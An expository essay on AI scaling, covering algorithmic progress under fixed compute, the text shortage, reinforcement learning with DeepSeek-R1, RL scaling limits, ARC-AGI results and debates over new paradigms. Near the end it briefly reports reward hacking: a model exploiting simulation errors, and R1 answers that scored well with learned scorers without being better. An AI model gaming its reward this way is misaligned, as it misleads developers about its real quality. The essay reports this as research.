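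The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run each year, one of the quantities they needed to measure. Experiments took an estimated 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which suggests the assumption could be badly wrong.

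The answer also depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed unimportant when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became valuable as models grew. Josephson takes such cases as evidence that researchers need large experiments. Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller ones, and that progress hadn't slowed even though the world could run fewer experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company might now use hundreds of H100s. This reasonably explains past progress, but it also implies that developers can learn a good deal without testing every idea at full scale.

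### Algorithmic progress without more compute

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI systems could make algorithms improve faster and faster while the supply of chips stayed the same. In their model this requires

return to research × research gain per point of capability × points gained from better algorithms > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. It equals 1 on the assumption that both triple each year. The last term is about 6.5, measured in points on Epoch AI's index of AI capability. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

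Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with Anthropic's recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. They concluded that progress was not yet speeding itself up in this way, though they thought the gain per point was increasing.

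This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If it grows only 1.5-fold, a rate that Cunningham and colleagues quote for small-scale training, the threshold rises to about 42%.

Scale dependence makes the past rate a doubtful guide, because compute was growing rapidly when researchers measured it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

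capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising *A* further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until compute grows too. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows how a brilliant automated researcher could make discoveries that nobody has enough chips to use.

They also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have the compute for them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Past progress would then understate what is possible with fixed compute.

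Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of progress, but expects the effect to be small. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, a company trains its best model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and uses 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next year, with better algorithms. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the gain appears to be about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should test the new algorithms at the old scale of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold.

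The correction is small because the company compares its algorithms with those of the previous year. Over a longer period, compute grows more and so inflates the result more. Using an earlier version of the measurements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought calculated that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the actual growth in compute. It would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and most of that gain came from the transformer.

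Davidson's argument is convincing if companies measure progress over short periods, but he could only guess that they do. Even the modest correction in his example lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, from ln 3.3 to ln 2.5. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, that would raise the threshold from 15% to about 20%. Davidson asked AI companies to publish tests of their new algorithms at the previous year's scale, which would replace his invented numbers with measured ones.

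## Trial and error with language models, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, developers used nearly all their training compute to teach language models to predict text. Since then they have added more and more training by trial and error. Text was running short, and pre-trained models had become good enough to solve hard problems some of the time. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute for this stage grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, to its successor o3. xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

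### The shortage of text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pre-training compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3% a year. At those rates, compute would multiply by about a million over ten years and text by about 1.3. A developer who follows Hoffmann's advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion needs twice as much text each time compute quadruples.

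The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Will scaling work?* (2023) presents the problem as a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The sceptic estimates that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, it would also take about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> tokens, and the sceptic puts the shortfall in training data at a factor of 100,000. The sceptic argues that training on the same text several times or adding pictures and video would make up only a small part of this shortfall.

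Kim and colleagues tested how far compute can replace missing text. They gave their models 200 million tokens and set no limit on compute. With standard methods, extra compute soon made the models worse. When a network was too large or read the text too many times, its loss on new text began to rise because it was memorizing its training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

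Two changes in method helped. One was stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling the network's weights towards zero during training. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual strength. Loss then fell steadily as the network grew, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large one. The other change was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. With networks of 300 million parameters, loss approached 3.34 as more networks were added, or 3.27 with settings chosen for averaging. Kim and colleagues estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the two changes together.

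Compute was unlimited in every case, so the differences between these limits come entirely from the method. A fivefold saving is also small compared with the shortage, since it would be used up in about two and a half years if the need for text doubled every year. Kim and colleagues extrapolated the estimate from models trained on far less text than commercial ones.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

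A model that learns by trial and error produces its own training data, but only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the attempt. On average, the first success takes

attempts = 1 / *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

| Chance of getting each step right | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 190 attempts | 1.4 billion | 6 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
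| 99% | 1.7 | 7 | 23,000 |
| 99.9% | 1.05 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

On a 200-step task, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of 190 million. Computing power growing fourfold a year would take nearly 14 years to increase by the same factor. Pre-training gives language models much of this reliability before trial and error begins, whereas Friedberg's 1958 learning machine had no way to get it beforehand.

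Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used the same formula to argue against language models. A model that writes one token after another may make an error at each token, so a long enough answer will almost certainly contain one. This is true, but an error makes the answer fail only if it is never corrected. If a model makes a mistake in 10% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those mistakes, 99% of its steps end up right. It then needs about seven attempts at the 200-step task instead of 1.4 billion.

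Patel's believer describes how training could build on early successes. A model that completes a programming task once in 100 attempts gets a reward for that success, and training continues until it succeeds ten times in 100 and then 90. It can then start on tasks twice as long. The sceptic replies that nobody has yet increased a model's underlying abilities this way, which was a fair objection in 2023.

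### How DeepSeek-R1 learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of such training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3's pre-trained network and repeated these steps:

1. The program selects 32 questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming exercises.
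2. The model writes 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning before the final result.
3. A fixed rule scores each answer. It compares a mathematical result with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. Answers in the required format also earn a reward.
4. GRPO, the method described earlier, rates each answer against the others to the same question. If four of the 16 are right and the rest wrong, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58.
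5. An update makes the tokens in highly rated answers more likely and those in the others less likely. It limits how far the model can move at once.
6. The updated model answers the next 32 questions.

The rule ignores the reasoning and scores only the result and the format. Over 10,400 rounds, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Khatri and colleagues estimated that the training took 100,000 hours of chip time, 3.75% of the compute used for pre-training.

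This trial and error would hardly have been possible without pre-training. A pre-trained model that solves 15.6% of problems has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, if the problems are equally hard. An untrained network would produce random tokens and get no useful score.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was difficult to use because it mixed English and Chinese and was poor at general writing. For the released version, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of conversational examples, a second round of trial and error, about 800,000 selected examples and a final round that included scores for helpfulness and safety. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1. On AIME it rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. Trial and error on checkable questions therefore produced nearly all the improvement in mathematics, but much less of the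 model's general usefulness.

### Software, office work and research

The same loop can train a model to act, if someone has mapped the process. For software, a developer can restore a public project's code to its state before an old bug was fixed. The model then edits files and runs commands, and the project's tests determine the score. In simulated office work, a program can check the final records, as AutomationBench does. A research task needs a measurable result, such as the time it takes to train a small network.

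Checking these results takes longer than comparing two numbers. Guo and colleagues made little use of trial and error on software engineering because the tests were slow, and R1 improved little on DeepSeek-V3 in that field. Research experiments take even more computing time. If each attempt required an hour-long experiment on eight chips, 5.3 million attempts would take about 43 million hours of chip time, more than 400 times what R1-Zero's training took.

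### Where the returns level off

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time measuring what this kind of training gains from more compute. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems and tested them on similar problems kept out of the training. The share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

score = *S*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub> / *C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

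Here *S*<sub>0</sub> is the starting score, *C* is the compute used and *A* is the ceiling the score approaches. At *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the model has made half the possible gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. With *B* at about 2, the value for their best method, three times *C*<sub>mid</sub> brings 90% of the gain and ten times brings 99%, which leaves only 1% for any further compute to add. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run correctly predicted the score at 100,000.

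Some changes in method only made the model reach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling. One of the largest effects came from using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The software that wrote the answers and the software that trained on them had been rounding numbers slightly differently. Without the change, no amount of compute would have brought the original method to 55%, so an apparent limit of trial and error can result from a small flaw. Once the researchers had combined all their improvements, however, undoing this one made little difference to the smaller of their two models.

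The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. A larger model matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the trial-and-error compute, then went well beyond it. Longer answers also raised the ceiling, though they slowed early progress.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 rounds of training almost equally well. Over another 150 rounds, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. A short run may therefore not show whether a ceiling is near. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

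### New abilities or greater reliability

A model can score higher because it has learned to solve new problems or because it has become more reliable at those it could already solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by allowing each model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

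Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems and found that most of it was sound, so lucky guesses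 don't explain the result. They concluded that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation from a stronger model did add new abilities.

Later experiments suggest that this conclusion is too general. Cheng and colleagues found that training could raise or lower coverage, the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task at which the original model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In mathematics itself, coverage more often fell. *ProRL* (2025) had already reported wider coverage after longer training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue's conclusion in its title.

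Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model used fewer methods per question than the original model, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a method that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is faster. This is limited evidence of new abilities, because if the original model used a method 5% of the time, 16 answers would miss it 44% of the time.

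Greater reliability can matter as much as a new ability. A model that needs many attempts to get an answer right is useful only to someone who can recognize the right answer. On long tasks, reliability determines whether a model can succeed. A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99% may have learned nothing new about any single step, but it can now sometimes finish a 200-step task that was practically impossible before.

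### How little each attempt teaches

The philosopher Toby Ord argued that trial and error uses compute very inefficiently. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he estimated that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training this way than by predicting text. Turing had noticed the same problem in 1950, when a teacher's rewards were the bottleneck. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its result provides, on average,

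information = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*)

A pass-or-fail result provides one bit of information on average when the chance of passing is one half, and only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. A model with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 can learn up to 2.8 bits from each token of text, or 28,000 bits from 10,000 tokens. An attempt of the same length that ends in a pass or a fail provides at most one bit. The gap grows as tasks get longer, because an attempt of a million tokens may still end in a single pass or fail.

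R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, less than one megabyte. DeepSeek-V3 had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 2.8 bits each, those tokens provided about eight million times as much information. Per unit of compute, trial and error provided about 290,000 times less information than training on those tokens, which is well within Ord's range.

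R1-Zero's AIME score still rose fivefold, so counting bits is a poor guide to the value of training. Much of the information in text is about details such as which of two synonyms the writer chose, while a score shows whether the whole attempt worked. The count does make Yue's interpretation more plausible, at least for R1-Zero, because a megabyte can be enough to change which existing skills a model uses but can hold very little new knowledge.

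In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also compared two ways of using more compute for OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more compute for trial-and-error training. If compute grew fourfold a year, that increase would take 6.6 years. The recent tenfold increases were feasible only because this training had started so small. R1-Zero's took 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training, so it could grow 27-fold before the two were equal. Ord therefore expected most future gains to come from letting models reason for longer, which makes every use more expensive.

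An online version, *How well does RL scale*, also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more compute for trial and error. This assumes that 1,000 times more inference compute can replace 100 times more training compute. At the exchange rate Jones measured in Hex, 225 times more inference compute would be enough, and Ord's method would give about 50,000 instead of a million. Both figures are large, but the twentyfold difference shows how uncertain the estimate is.

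Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on scaling trial and error, and that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. The reply is convincing about the cost of existing abilities, but it doesn't settle how much it will cost to first reach the next level.

### Learning and search in the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests help distinguish better learning from search that uses more computing power. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help.

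In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported that a preview version of o3 scored 76% at about $26 per puzzle and 88% with 172 times as much compute, or about $4,500 per puzzle. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 12 points came from more search. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 per puzzle. The cost had fallen more than 8,000-fold while the score rose, so more search can't explain the improvement, and better training must account for most of it.

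Some of that training may have been practice on similar puzzles, since developers can generate them by the million and check them automatically. ARC Prize has responded with harder tests. Leading models at first scored a few per cent on ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 77% at about a dollar per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. Blind search therefore scores poorly even if it eventually solves a game. People can solve all the games, while the best AI system at the test's release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

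In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages what the model can refer back to.

| Set-up for GPT-6 Astra | What it provides | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | The same support for every developer's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter harness | Features designed by OpenAI for managing the model's record of earlier events | 99.9% |

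OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare models and said it was not claiming Astra had general intelligence. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is strong evidence that models had become better at learning unfamiliar games, though developers could again have trained on similar ones. The additional 37 points in the higher score came from better software around the network, which improved the system without more training.

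### Whether present methods are enough

#### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argued that human writing can't take AI much beyond what people already know. They wanted programs to learn continuously from their own actions, with rewards based on real-world measurements, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. Their best example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

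Results from 2026 support them where such a checker exists. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI model produced in one batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. They also mention a program of 500,000 lines that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the Linux operating system. (OpenAI warned that those of its proofs without a computer check could contain errors.)

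The language models behind these successes had first learned from human writing, so the results don't show that experience can replace human data. Trial and error needs some correct attempts early on, and the human writing made those possible. Rewards from the world may also be slow or misleading. A program that coaches someone to lower their heart rate has to wait weeks for a result, and the rate may fall because the person is ill and resting more.

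#### Learning from fewer examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped show the value of scale with AlexNet in 2012, thinks the field needs new ideas. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In a 2025 interview with Patel, he compared current models to a student who has practised for programming competitions for 10,000 hours. That student wins competitions, but a more broadly talented student who practised for 100 hours will probably have the better career. He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform what models can do.

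Cheng's experiments partly support him. Practice in mathematics reliably improved the models' mathematics, but it improved their performance in some other subjects and harmed it in others. These effects also differed between two models trained on the same problems. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his view, because the games reward quick learning in a new situation. But the games are small and fully mapped, unlike the second student's career.

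LeCun blames the models' goal of predicting words. He proposes systems that learn an abstract model of the world from video and other observations, leaving out unimportant detail, and use it to plan. *Transformer* illustrates inefficient learning with driving. Its reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving test in Florida, or 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, about 130,000 times as far.

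This comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo's total is the distance its cars have driven rather than the minimum they needed to learn to drive, and the company can copy one trained system into every car. A teenager also starts with years of practice at seeing and moving and a brain shaped by evolution. Patel's believer makes a similar point about language models. People still need far less practice. LeCun's approach has produced a robot that can move objects it has never seen, but this kind of planning still works only for fairly short and specific tasks. By 2026 the approach had not matched language models at general intellectual work.

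#### The need for a breakthrough

In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that scaling had not led to general intelligence and that industry leaders were losing faith in it. His main evidence was a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who bet that researchers would find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Altman's remark is weaker than Marcus's headline, because someone can expect a better method and still think the existing one could succeed.

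Marcus also counts Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who have given up on scaling alone. But in late 2025 Hassabis said that developers should push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key part of general intelligence and might be all of it. He suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

The results of 2026 don't settle this disagreement, partly because the two sides mean different things by scaling. Marcus is right if scaling means training the language models of 2022 on more text. Since then developers have added trial and error, long reasoning and the use of software tools. But these are general methods that improve with more compute, so someone who agrees with *The Bitter Lesson* can count them as successes of scaling.

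The blogger Scott Alexander argued that even a need for new ideas would not imply a long delay. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. The chance that the next breakthrough takes longer than *t* years is then

*T* / (*T* + *t*)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the formula gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. He added that a new method would spread quickly because the computers would already exist. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT had gone into building larger models.

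His point about computers is persuasive, and close to Moravec's old argument that computing power makes good ideas easier to exploit. His dates are much less convincing, because they rest on one past interval for each size of advance, and the next important advance might not be the one that general intelligence requires. If several are necessary, the delays add up. A new method might also need data or experience that no one has collected, and idle chips alone would not supply it. Genewein and colleagues think that self-generated experience may overcome the shortage of data fairly smoothly, but that present methods may equally well reach their limits by the end of the decade.

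### Work that is hard to practise

Much valuable work is hard to map, repeat or score. A company can simulate its accounting software, but not the customers, rivals and regulators who will respond to its next product. A simulation of these people would be only as good as its designers' understanding of them, and a program that practised in it might learn to exploit its errors.

Other work exists in the real world but takes too long to repeat. Many copies of a model can make attempts at once, but each update has to wait for the results of the last. The table shows how long R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take if each had to wait for one attempt.

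| Length of one attempt | Time for 10,400 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 14 months |
| 1 day | 28 years |
| 1 month | 870 years |

Using more attempts per update can reduce the number of updates needed. Cheng and colleagues obtained clear gains from 200 updates, but these would take almost 17 years if each attempt lasted a month. Developers can score intermediate steps, as OpenAI did with gold in Dota 2, but then they have to know which steps lead to success. Practising on short tasks may also prepare a model for long ones, which is probably the best hope for work of this kind.

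Scoring answers is the hardest problem in tasks where quality is a matter of judgement. If it cost $10 to have a person judge each answer, judging 5.3 million answers would cost $53 million, and people would still disagree about many of them. Developers therefore train a second model to imitate human preferences and use its scores instead. Patel's believer expects this to work because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

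DeepSeek ran into this difficulty when training R1. Guo and colleagues trained one model to score answers for helpfulness, using 66,000 pairs of answers, and another to score them for safety, using 106,000 examples. They used these scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds in R1's final stage, because longer training produced answers that scored well without being better. They had avoided scoring models for mathematics for the same reason, relying instead on a reliable check, and there more compute had made the model better at mathematics.
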